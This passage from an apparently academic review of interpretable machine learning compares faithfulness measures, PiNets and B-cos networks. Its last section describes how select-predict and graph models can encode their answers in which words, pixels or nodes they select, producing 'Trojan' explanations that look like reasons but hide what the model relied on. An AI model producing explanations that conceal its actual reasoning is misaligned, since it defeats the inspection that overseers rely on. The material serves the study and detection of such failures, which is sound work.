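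Tests will rarely show that an explanation is completely faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong for some inputs. They want measures of how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. Their argument does not apply to the final sum of a readable model, which simplifies nothing, unless someone treats that sum as an account of the model's whole reasoning.

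### When measures of faithfulness disagree

In the film review, naming both words is best by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so the two measures do not quite contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any two of their three measures, there are explanations of the same prediction that the two measures rank in opposite orders.

The proof uses one model with four yes-or-no features. When all four are on, s is 20. (Dividing s by 20 turns it into a probability without changing any rankings.) Switching off each feature alone lowers s by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the proof uses the two features that each explanation scores highest.

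| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The explanation in the top row gets all four single-feature drops exactly right but comes last on the other two measures. Features 1 and 2 matter most when everything else is present, but on their own they give a score of only 1, whereas features 2 and 3 give 7. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange. Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the reversals, so the proof does not show how often they occur in practice. For evidence on real measures, they cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020),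 who used reliability tests from psychometrics and found that measures of image heatmaps do not all capture the same notion of fidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the correct measure of faithfulness, because faithfulness is an "incompletely specified relation" between a model and an explanation. Most explanations don't have a definite enough meaning to be judged accurate or inaccurate. For example, a highlighted word can mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word alone is enough to produce it. A list of scores can be a forecast of how the prediction would change, or only a ranking. Before measuring faithfulness, researchers have to decide what the explanation means, which changed inputs test it, and how to combine the results.

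They show that eight existing measures differ only in these choices. Some measures check whether the scores predict changes in the output, some check whether disturbing the named features changes the output, and others check whether the named features are enough to preserve it. The choice of measure should depend on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues work through one case, the notices that American lenders send to people they turn down.

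This is convincing for cases like the film review. A developer who wants to stop a model relying on artefacts needs comprehensiveness, because an explanation that includes only one of two interchangeable artefacts leaves the other in place. A doctor who wants to know whether the scan adequately supports a diagnosis may need only sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues' framework does not settle how alignment relates to the eight measures of faithfulness. They distinguish an incomplete specification of faithfulness from a dispute about what faithfulness is. In their example of a dispute, some people think the model's internal computation must run through the explanation, while others think removing the explanation must lower the model's score. The first requirement is very close to alignment, but the framework excludes it by admitting only measures that use nothing but the model's scores on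 the original and changed inputs. That restriction is part of why the eight measures share a standard of accuracy. Choosing between alignment and comprehensiveness therefore means choosing which kind of fact about the model matters, rather than how to fill in the details of a shared definition.

### Alignment as one part of faithfulness

Lobet and Chiaromonte use "faithfulness" more widely. Alignment is one of their four criteria for a faithful explanation, which should be meaningful, aligned, robust and sufficient (MARS). In their example, a network has to label a photograph of a cat and a litter box as "cat".

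A meaningful explanation contains what is truly relevant, so it highlights the cat and not the litter box. An aligned explanation directly underlies the prediction. A robust explanation does not depend on the context, so it stays the same when someone removes the litter box from the picture. A sufficient explanation contains enough to recover the prediction, so if one keeps only the highlighted parts and runs the network again, the label should still be "cat". The cat's head might be enough, but its tail might not.

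An explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A post-hoc heatmap might highlight the cat although the network relied on the litter box. This heatmap would be meaningful, but the highlighted pixels might not be enough to recover the label. An aligned heatmap over the litter box might be enough to recover the label but miss the cat entirely. Lobet and Chiaromonte also point out that what an explanation highlights can differ from what determines the highlighting. A network might use the litter box to locate the cat and then highlight only the cat, which would make its explanation meaningful but not robust.

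Calling all four criteria faithfulness is misleading, because two of them judge the network as well as the explanation. Suppose a network recognises cats by their litter boxes and its heatmap accurately shows this. The heatmap is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and it is very useful because the developer can see from it that the network is bad. But it is neither meaningful nor robust by the MARS criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against testing faithfulness with human-provided labels, because these reflect what the model should do. Lobet and Chiaromonte want to design networks whose explanations are good in every respect, so it makes sense for them to measure all four criteria. But a low MARS score alone does not show whether the explanation misrepresents the network or the network has learned the wrong thing.

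Meaningfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, particularly when expert annotations determine what counts as relevant. The two would differ if a network detected a real sign of disease that no doctor had yet recognised. A heatmap highlighting that sign would be meaningful, but doctors would probably find it implausible.

MARS also has no counterpart to comprehensiveness. An explanation of the film review that contained only "superb" would be sufficient. If the network worked like model B, the explanation would also be aligned. Only a comparison with annotations that marked both words would show that the other word was missing.

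### Other meanings of "alignment"

Several other papers on explanations use the word "alignment" differently. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and add a condition about how people interpret explanations. People read intentions into explanations. When a model highlights a few words of a review, one person may think the model summarized the review in those words and then based its decision on them, while another may think it decided first and then chose the words as supporting evidence. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it accurately describes what caused the decision and people's interpretation of it matches how the model behaves.

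Their example is a modular network, which answers a question by assembling smaller networks into a chain. The chain is an exact record of the computation, but readers will misunderstand it if a smaller network named "count" does something other than counting. Explanatory alignment mostly doesn't depend on how readers understand an explanation, though it does require features to be interpretable. An explanation is just as aligned if a reader mistakes a feature's contribution for the effect of removing that feature.

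A second group of papers uses "alignment" to mean agreement with human knowledge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), a study of trust among students and doctors, counts a dog detector's heatmap as aligned if it highlights the dog. The study combines alignment with faithfulness to get four kinds of explanation. For example, a heatmap is faithful but unaligned if it correctly shows that the detector relied on the background.

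*Explanation Alignment* measures how well a heatmap agrees with a human annotation. It either divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, or checks whether the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotation. In one experiment, the researchers added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images in which the colour indicated the digit, and another on images with random colours. Both were more than 98 per cent accurate when the colours matched the digits. But the highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit in 70 per cent of images for the network trained with random colours, and in 5 per cent for the other.

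The poor result came from the network, not the heatmap. When the researchers randomised the colours, that network's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 per cent, so the heatmaps had correctly highlighted the square. They were also gradient maps, which Lobet and Chiaromonte would count as misaligned. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that agreement with human expectations does not make an explanation correct. If a model relies on a spurious correlation, a correct explanation has to highlight it. They add that such agreement makes explanations easier to understand, although people can also learn new expectations, such as that punctuation affects a model's predictions.

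*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) uses "alignment" for agreement between an explanation and the process that generated the data. An explanation has direction alignment if it is right about whether a change in a feature raises or lowers the real outcome. It has strength alignment if it ranks the features in their true order of importance. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for example about which features of a smartphone customers prefer.

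They then ran SHAP and LIME on simulated data, for which they knew the true process. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. The main causes were correlated features and the many equally accurate models that use the features differently.

Explanatory alignment cannot remove either cause. In an extreme case, two features always have the same value, but only the first affects the outcome. The models ŷ = x₁ and ŷ = x₂ are equally accurate, and because they are linear, both have perfectly aligned explanations. But only ŷ = x₁ describes the real process. Lobet and Chiaromonte hope that readable networks will help scientists make discoveries, and for that, an explanation has to describe the world correctly as well as the model.

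### Having one property without another

| Explanation | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links, for a spam score that a hidden black box computed from the sender's name | Alignment | Faithfulness, as measured by changing the input |
| LIME's highlighting of snow, for the husky classifier | Faithfulness, as measured by changing the input | Alignment |
| Text from a generator that learned from human explanations | Plausibility | Any guarantee of faithfulness |
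| Heatmap over the litter box, for a network that relies on the litter box | Faithfulness | Meaningfulness |
| Heatmap over the cat, for a network that relies on the litter box | Meaningfulness | Faithfulness |
| "Superb" alone, for the film review | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| Weight on x₂, for the model ŷ = x₂ when only x₁ affects the outcome | Alignment | Agreement with the process that generated the data |

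## Networks that predict from their own explanations

Alignment depends on how engineers build a model, so Lobet and Chiaromonte propose a design meant to guarantee alignment, the pointwise-interpretable network (PiNet). "Pointwise" means that each input gets its own explanation. A PiNet is a pseudo-linear model that computes its weights with a two-part neural network.

Suppose a PiNet predicts whether a photograph shows a cat. Its encoder compresses the photograph into internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Its decoder then expands these numbers into a grid of the same size as the photograph, with one coefficient for each pixel. (Lobet and Chiaromonte call the weights π(x) "coefficients", which distinguishes them from the weights that the network learned in training.) The network multiplies each coefficient by the brightness of its pixel, then adds up the products and a constant. A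 high total means "cat". The grid of coefficients is the explanation, and people can view it as a heatmap. If there are several outputs, such as a score for each of ten animals, the decoder produces a separate grid for each output.

Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication the "second look" because it uses the features again after the encoder has used them. An ordinary network ends with a weighted sum of features it learned, but in a PiNet the developer chooses the features, so the network supplies only the coefficients.

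For images, a drawback of the second look is that a black pixel adds nothing to the score, however large its coefficient, because its brightness is zero. Brightness may also be irrelevant to recognising a cat, since cats come in many colours. The "soft" variant therefore replaces every feature's value with 1 and adds up the coefficients. This loosens the connection between coefficients and features. In a spam filter, the coefficient labelled "links" could raise the score of an email that has no links, whereas in the normal second look it would contribute nothing.

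### Training for better explanations

The usual training procedure penalises only wrong predictions. Lobet and Chiaromonte add a penalty for unstable explanations, which they call recursive stabilisation. After computing the coefficients for an image, the network multiplies the image by them, which darkens the parts with low coefficients. It then runs again on the filtered image. The penalty is

‖π(x) − π′(x)‖,

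the distance between the first explanation and the second. Suppose the first explanation highlights a cat, but the network used the litter box to find it. The filtered image no longer shows the litter box, so the second explanation will probably differ from the first. The penalty pushes the network to find the cat without the box.

This works only if the explanation leaves out part of the image. If every coefficient is 1, the filtered image is the original image and the penalty is zero. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore expect the benefit when the filtered image is sparse.

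Another way to improve the explanations is to average several PiNets. The average is itself a pseudo-linear model, and so just as readable. For M networks,

(1/M) Σₘ (aₘ + Σ πₘ(x)z) = ā + Σ π̄(x)z,

where ā and π̄ are the averages of the constants and the coefficients. If three spam filters give links coefficients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average filter is a PiNet with a coefficient of 0.5. The algebra works for scores but not for probabilities, so developers have to average before converting the score into a probability. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one network gives links a coefficient of 1 and another gives them −1, the averaged explanation shows no effect.

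Finally, developers can train a PiNet on true explanations when these are available, such as images on which someone has marked the cat. Training then penalises both wrong predictions and the distance between the network's coefficients and the marked pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte call this strong supervision and warn that it also gives people with conflicting interests a way to bias the explanations.

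### Finding triangles

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested these variants on ToyShapes, a set of synthetic images. Each image has four quadrants, and each may contain a square, a triangle or a circle. The shapes vary in size and shade, the backgrounds vary in shade, and a quarter of the shapes are outlines. The network has to decide whether the image contains at least one triangle. Because a program drew the images, the researchers know exactly which pixels belong to triangles.

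They trained 30 networks of each variant on 1,000 images, starting each network from new random weights and setting aside 200 of the images to check the training. As a baseline, they trained 30 ordinary convolutional networks with the same architecture as the PiNets' encoder and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM. They also built 30 ensembles, each of which averaged ten PiNets.

To measure how well a heatmap marks the triangles, they multiplied two averages over 1,000 test images:

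detection score = (share of triangle pixels marked) × (share of other pixels left unmarked).

A method that marks 90 per cent of the triangle pixels and leaves 80 per cent of the other pixels unmarked scores 0.72. A method that gives every pixel in every image the same value c, between 0 and 1, scores c(1 − c), which is at most 0.25. The researchers scored each heatmap twice, once with its continuous values and once after a threshold had set every pixel to 0 or 1.

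With thresholds, PiNets were competitive with Grad-CAM, although some PiNets did worse. Without thresholds, even the simpler working variants did better than Grad-CAM. Blur probably explains part of this difference. Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid, so its heatmaps spill over the edges of a shape, and a threshold can trim the excess. PiNets that reached a detection score of 0.9 did so over a wider range of thresholds, which would make it easier to choose a threshold by eye.

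Among the PiNets, the normal second look gave better and more consistent explanations than the soft variant, and recursive stabilisation and averaging improved them further. Strong supervision produced a large gain from only 25 true maps, added to the 800 labelled images used for training. The maps in ToyShapes are free and perfect, but a hospital would have to pay experts to draw them, and the experts might disagree.

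The detection score measures how meaningful an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the network. If a network recognised a triangle from one sharp corner alone, a heatmap of only that corner would be faithful but get a low score. The comparison with Grad-CAM therefore shows which combination of network and explanation marks triangles best, but not which explanations are more faithful to their networks.

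Lobet and Chiaromonte also ran the networks on the filtered images to see whether they still predicted correctly. Ensembles lost the least accuracy and varied the least, followed by PiNets with recursive stabilisation. The test mainly measures sufficiency. The researchers hoped it would also capture robustness to context, but concluded that this needs a more sophisticated experiment.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless maps

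One variant used what Lobet and Chiaromonte call a naive decoder, which was inadequate for the task. These PiNets predicted very accurately, but their heatmaps looked random and detected triangles very poorly. No threshold made the heatmaps useful, and the researchers labelled the variant "do not use".

The naive PiNets' explanations are still aligned. They meet all three conditions as well as the best PiNets' explanations do, because the networks built their predictions from these maps.

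The training cannot prevent meaningless maps because the penalty for wrong predictions depends on the coefficients only through their sum. For example, take an image of four pixels with a triangle in the first, and a soft PiNet that computes its score as

ŷ = −2 + 4(π₁ + π₂ + π₃ + π₄).

| Where the explanation points | Coefficients | Sum | Score | Probability of a triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
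| To the triangle | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| To the last pixel | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Nowhere in particular | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The right answer is "triangle", so all three explanations get the same small penalty. The penalty also doesn't favour the first pixel as training continues, because raising any one coefficient by 0.01 raises the score by 0.04. With a normal second look, each coefficient's effect is proportional to its pixel's brightness. That doesn't solve the problem, because triangles in ToyShapes have no characteristic brightness.

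More labelled images would not help either. Suppose one soft PiNet marks triangles perfectly, and a second computes the same coefficients but shuffles their positions in a fixed way. Their coefficients have the same sum for every image, so both networks fit any set of labels equally well.

A PiNet could even set every coefficient to 1 when its encoder has found a triangle and to 0 when it has not. Its predictions would be perfect, but its heatmaps would be uniform and only repeat the answer. Recursive stabilisation would not penalise this, because each second explanation would match the first. Multiplying by 1 leaves an image with a triangle unchanged, and multiplying by 0 turns an image without one into a black square, which still has no triangle. The naive PiNets did not do exactly this, since their accuracy fell sharply on the filtered images.

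The better PiNets avoid the problem mainly through their decoder, which mirrors the encoder and consists of transposed convolutions, layers that enlarge a small grid into a bigger one. Each coefficient depends on the nearby part of the smaller grid, and the same learned rule applies at every position. This makes it hard for the decoder to shuffle positions, so the easiest way to raise the sum for an image with a triangle is probably to raise the coefficients near the triangle. The soft variant's results support this account, because it had the better decoder and detected triangles far better than the naive variant, even without a normal second look.

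Lobet and Chiaromonte conclude that with an adequate decoder, meaningful explanations become "a precondition to predictive accuracy". The experiment supports the weaker claim that training with this decoder on this task tended to produce meaningful explanations, since a heatmap that marked only part of each triangle could give equally accurate predictions. They acknowledge that convergence to highly meaningful explanations is "far from guaranteed" when the label only records whether a triangle is present.

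A developer without true maps would also struggle to tell whether a decoder is adequate. High accuracy doesn't show that it is, since the naive PiNets were accurate too. Running the network on filtered images would have revealed their flaw without annotations, but it would not detect a PiNet that sets its coefficients all to 1 or all to 0. The developer would be left to judge whether the heatmaps seem sensible, which is a test of plausibility.

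### Finding floods

A yes-or-no label constrains the sum only loosely, because any high enough total gives the right answer. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore tried a task in which the sum has to equal a particular number. They used Sen1Floods11, a set of satellite images in which people have labelled each pixel as water, not water, or no valid data (because of clouds, for instance).

The baseline network, called SegNet, learned from the label of every pixel, while the PiNet learned only from the number of pixels of each kind in each image. The PiNet assigns each pixel three probabilities, one for each kind. Its second look is soft, so it estimates the flooded area by adding up the water probabilities. The two networks otherwise have the same architecture, including an encoder pretrained on other satellite images and left unchanged.

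| Measure | PiNet | SegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Water: overlap with the hand-drawn map | 0.256 | 0.332 |
| Water: share detected | 0.802 | 0.904 |
| Not water: overlap with the hand-drawn map | 0.819 | 0.814 |
| Not water: share detected | 0.959 | 0.940 |

The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two maps share divided by their combined area. Both networks detected most of the water but also gave other pixels some probability of being water. Floods cover a small part of most images, so doing this for even a few per cent of the remaining pixels can lower the IoU for water considerably.

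The PiNet did clearly worse on water and about equally well elsewhere. It found 80 per cent of the water, which is a good result given that its training data did not show where the water was. This could matter in practice because totals are often cheaper to collect than labels for every pixel.

Lobet and Chiaromonte take the result as confirmation that a well-designed PiNet has to form meaningful explanations to predict accurately. But the flooded area gives no more information about where the water is than a label gives about where the triangle is. Moving all the water probabilities to the other side of the image would not change the total. The PiNet probably located the water because of its decoder and its encoder's earlier training. A PiNet with a naive decoder would have been a useful comparison.

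The evidence for PiNets is still preliminary. In ToyShapes, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test images they used for scoring, which makes the scores that use thresholds somewhat too high for both PiNets and Grad-CAM. They did not study whether the explanations help anyone understand a network or notice its mistakes, or test a PiNet on high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnoses.

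### B-cos networks

PiNets are not the only neural networks whose predictions one can write as weighted sums of the input. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, achieve this by changing the basic calculation inside the network. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, normally computes

|w| · |x| · cos θ,

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of its weight vector and its input vector, and θ is the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weights at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

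|x| · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ).

If the angle between a neuron's weights and its input is 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5. An ordinary neuron with weights of length 1 then returns half the length of its input, and a B-cos neuron with B = 2 returns a quarter. A B-cos neuron can give a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. Training favours large outputs for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

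One can also read the B-cos neuron as an ordinary weighted sum whose weights shrink by the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹. A whole layer is then a matrix that depends on the layer's input, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), with

prediction = W(x) · x.

For a photograph, the row of W(x) for the class "dog" has a weight for each colour value of each pixel. These weights tend to look like the dog when viewed as a picture.

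Many ordinary networks can be rewritten in a similar way. In a ReLU network, each neuron passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so once we know which neurons are at zero, the rest of the calculation is linear. But *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos method to graphs, points out that the resulting weights generally lack the meaning that B-cos weights have.

Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations on 500 grids, each made of nine images from different classes. A good explanation for one class should highlight the image of that class and ignore the other eight. The networks' own explanations scored nearly perfectly and beat every post-hoc method tested on the same networks, including LIME and Grad-CAM.

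Despite these results, B-cos networks seem to fail Lobet and Chiaromonte's condition of immediate precedence. A B-cos network passes the photograph through one layer after another, rather than computing W(x) first and then applying it. Each layer's shrinking factors depend on the previous layer's output, so the network has essentially finished its prediction by the time all the factors in W(x) are known. W(x) itself has to be assembled separately, which Böhle and colleagues do with a backward pass through the network.

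A B-cos network fails immediate precedence only because of the order of its calculations. A programmer could run the network once to collect the factors, multiply the matrices to get W(x), and only then apply W(x) to the photograph. The new program would satisfy immediate precedence while giving the same predictions and explanations. If users care about the content of the explanation, it is hard to see why they should prefer the new program. The order matters more for networks that compute their explanation in a side branch, because the explanation may then not match the prediction, whereas in a B-cos network W(x) times x always equals the prediction.

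W(x) also covers more of the network than a PiNet's coefficients, which describe only the final sum, because it combines the weights of every layer. Neither explains why the network produced these weights for this input.

### The cost in computing time and accuracy

Built-in explanations take extra computing. PiNets have a decoder to train as well as an encoder, and recursive stabilisation requires a second run for each image. An ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computing. Böhle and colleagues found that B-cos networks took up to 60 per cent longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, though they expected better software to reduce this. Developers can avoid much of the training by converting an existing network. *B-cosification* (2024) reports that converted networks matched B-cos networks trained from scratch in as little as a ninth of the training time.

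Researchers disagree more about whether built-in explanations also make predictions less accurate. Lobet and Chiaromonte report no loss for PiNets, but they were unlikely to find one on ToyShapes, because the task is easy and they kept only networks that reached 98 per cent accuracy on held-out images.

B-cos networks have faced a harder test, the ImageNet collection of photographs.

| Architecture | Ordinary network, % correct | B-cos version, % correct |
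|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| InceptionNet | 77.3 | 75.4 |

Training the B-cos DenseNet for twice as long raised its accuracy to 74.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary DenseNet's. The ordinary network did not get extra training, so this does not quite show that the loss in accuracy disappears. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), a larger network reached 80.2 per cent after a long training run, 3.2 points more than after a short one. Longer training can evidently make up for some of the lost accuracy, but it takes more computing.

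Choosing B in a B-cos network also involves a small trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the explanations much better at locating the right object but lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent.

Older select-predict models lost considerably more accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled 25 results for three such designs, published between 2016 and 2020, on tasks such as classifying news articles and film reviews. The models made between 0 and 199 per cent more errors than similar models that read the full text, with a median increase of 20 per cent. An increase of that size would mean 12 errors in 100 texts instead of 10. The underlying networks differed between studies, so the figures can't show which design is best.

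A select-predict model can lose accuracy because its second part sees only a piece of the text, often about a fifth of it. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this loss to the first part summarising the text imperfectly, and add that some tasks may not suit a summary at all. PiNets and B-cos networks don't have this problem because they use the whole input.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. She said that when the data have meaningful features, as in a table of patients' ages and test results, complicated models often do no better than much simpler ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes mixed evidence. For example, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2011) compared models on 16 drug-research tasks and found that opaque ensembles were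 more accurate than decision trees and similar models, but only to a limited extent.

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find that a sufficiently flexible interpretable model performs only slightly worse than an opaque one. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. XGBoost, an opaque collection of decision trees, beat the paper's interpretable neural network on six datasets, by 0.02 or less on five and by 0.064 on the other. Logistic regression, a linear model for classification, came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but scored only 0.358 on another, where XGBoost scored 0.974. Rudin's claim about simple models therefore seems to hold for some datasets and fail badly for others.

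*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) likewise finds that an interpretable version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performs comparably to its opaque counterpart on data in tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that methods searching for a model with as few parts as possible take much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

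The smallest loss of accuracy appears in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026). Its models predict by taking a weighted average of known answers, giving more weight to cases similar to the new one. Across 55 datasets, three versions averaged between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.91 per cent for a similar opaque model. The best opaque system in the same family, an ensemble, reached 83.33 per cent.

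These models probably lose so little accuracy because they are still partly opaque. A neural network determines which cases are similar, using 512 internal numbers for each case, and only the weighted average is readable. PiNets are split the same way, so the network that computes the coefficients can do nearly everything an ordinary network can, including working out the answer before it produces the coefficients.

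## How an explanation can cause a prediction and still hide the reason

In a select-predict model, a selector processes the whole text and passes some of its words to a predictor. The selector may therefore compute the answer first and use the selected words to convey it. Explanation and prediction seem tightly linked in these models because the predictor receives only the selected words, so many researchers treat those words as the explanation by definition.

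*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose explanations cause its predictions but hide the reasons for them. An ordinary, unreadable classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word of the review if the answer is "positive" and the first two words if it is "negative". The predictor learns that one word means "positive" and two mean "negative". This model is as accurate as the classifier inside it, and every prediction depends on the selected words. But the explanation for a negative prediction might be "The film", which doesn't show what the classifier found in the review.

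Users would soon notice that such explanations are useless, so Zheng and colleagues add a version that is harder to detect. The selector passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words in the review, depending on the classifier's answer. These words look like good reasons, although the classifier may have relied on something else. A developer could then train a single network to imitate the classifier and the selector together. This network would look like a normal select-predict model, and an inspector would find no separate classifier.

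Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a Trojan if it carries information in a way its readers do not expect. When the explanation is a selection of words from the input, the information can be encoded in the position or number of those words, or even in how many commas the selection includes. Such an explanation does cause the prediction, but a reader who looks at what the words mean will miss the reason for it.

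A dominant selector, in their terms, also makes the decision itself, but the words it passes on do point to the answer. In their invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Suppose also that the selector learned from passages people had marked as reasons, and that people avoid marking "Iran" because it would look prejudiced. Training then rewards the selector for using "Iran" to reach its answer and passing on "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, but the explanation doesn't show this.

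### Evidence that models use such codes

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real select-predict models might contain codes by training new classifiers that could see which positions in a text the selector had chosen, but none of the words. On film reviews, where guessing is right half the time, these classifiers were 54 per cent accurate for one select-predict design and 69 per cent for another. On news articles in four categories, where guessing is right a quarter of the time, they were 35 to 42 per cent accurate across three designs.

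The patterns therefore carry some information about the answer, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictors use that information. A selector that chose words only for their meaning could produce similar patterns. For example, if negative reviews tend to give their verdict near the end, the verdict's position helps predict whether it is negative.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues give much stronger evidence in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They trained a select-predict method called L2X on images of handwritten digits and let the selector pass only one of each image's 784 pixels to the predictor. The predictor named the right digit 96 per cent of the time, which the brightness of one pixel could never allow. They then trained another network, EVAL-X, on random selections of pixels, so that it could not learn to infer the digit from the selector's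 choice. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4 per cent of the time, about the rate of guessing among ten digits, so nearly all the information L2X's predictor used lay in which pixel the selector had chosen.

This code emerged without anyone programming it, because the researchers trained the two parts together and rewarded them for right answers from few pixels. Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding is the best solution under such a reward if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers. The selector can reserve one pixel for each of the ten digits, so passing on a second pixel would add to the penalty without improving the predictions. When the answer is uncertain, combinations of pixels can also encode probabilities, since even ten pixels allow 1,024 different selections.

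Jethani and colleagues also prove that the best-scoring explanations leave out features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's level of troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can use the troponin level to pass on only the right image. The predictor can then infer how to interpret the image from which one it received, so the explanation never needs to include troponin. In simulated data with a feature of this kind, three select-predict methods included it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

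Similar codes appear in networks for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explainable graph networks, in which one part extracts a piece of the graph and another predicts from that piece. In one dataset, every graph has some red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node, and the task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red. The green and violet nodes are useless for this, since every graph has both. But the first part can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise.

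Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can achieve the best possible score this way, provided every graph contains a suitable node for each answer. The proof does not show that training would find such solutions, so the team also trained networks in the normal way, and some did learn codes. Two designs reached 98 and 99 per cent accuracy on the coloured graphs while highlighting the green and violet nodes. One recognised handwritten digits with 87 per cent accuracy while highlighting the background, and another classified film reviews with 82.5 per cent accuracy while highlighting punctuation and words like "the".

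Other networks gave sensible explanations for the same data, highlighting the digit itself or the emotional words in a review. The researchers had also adjusted the training to favour small explanations. This probably makes codes more likely, because a small explanation has less room for real evidence. But users generally want short explanations, so developers have a reason to make the same adjustment.

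### Whether a simple last step prevents this

Lobet and Chiaromonte could reply that select-predict models do not meet their definition of alignment in the first place. The predictor is usually a neural network, so more than a simple operation stands between the explanation and the prediction. This is correct, but a code can be so simple that addition is enough to read it. In Zheng and colleagues' first example, let each selected word have a coefficient of −1 and every other word a coefficient of 0, and compute

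ŷ = 1.5 + π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ.

Selecting one word gives a score of 0.5 ("positive"), and selecting two gives −0.5 ("negative"). The model computes the coefficients itself, adds them up, and attaches them to readable words. The explanation meets all three conditions for alignment but is as uninformative as before.

Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that a network which produces a new linear model for each input could use the coefficients to encode its answer. The spam filter with a hidden black box did this by putting its whole score down to the number of links. The following derivations, which come from none of these papers, show less obvious ways of doing it. Take any function f and any input x that is not all zeros, and set

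π(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ². Multiplying each coefficient by its feature and adding up the results gives

f(x) · (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / ‖x‖² = f(x).

The contributions always add up to the prediction, but they depend only on the prediction and the sizes of the features. A feature with a large value gets a large contribution even if f doesn't use it. Anyone who has the input and the prediction can calculate these coefficients without access to the model, so they provide no new information about how it works.

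The coefficients are also far from unique. Suppose a model calculates the dose of a drug by multiplying the number of tablets, x₁, by the grams of drug in each tablet, x₂. For two tablets of one gram each, the dose is two grams, and all of these explanations give the right total:

| Coefficients | Contribution of the number of tablets | Contribution of the strength | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
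| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The coefficients in the middle row come from a model with π(x) = (x₂, 0). It computes x₂ · x₁ + 0 · x₂, which is the correct dose for every input. Its explanation always gives the strength of the tablets a coefficient of zero. But doubling the strength from one gram to two raises the dose from two grams to four, because the strength is hidden in the coefficient for the number of tablets. In general, the effect of a small change in feature j is

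∂ŷ/∂xⱼ = πⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ.

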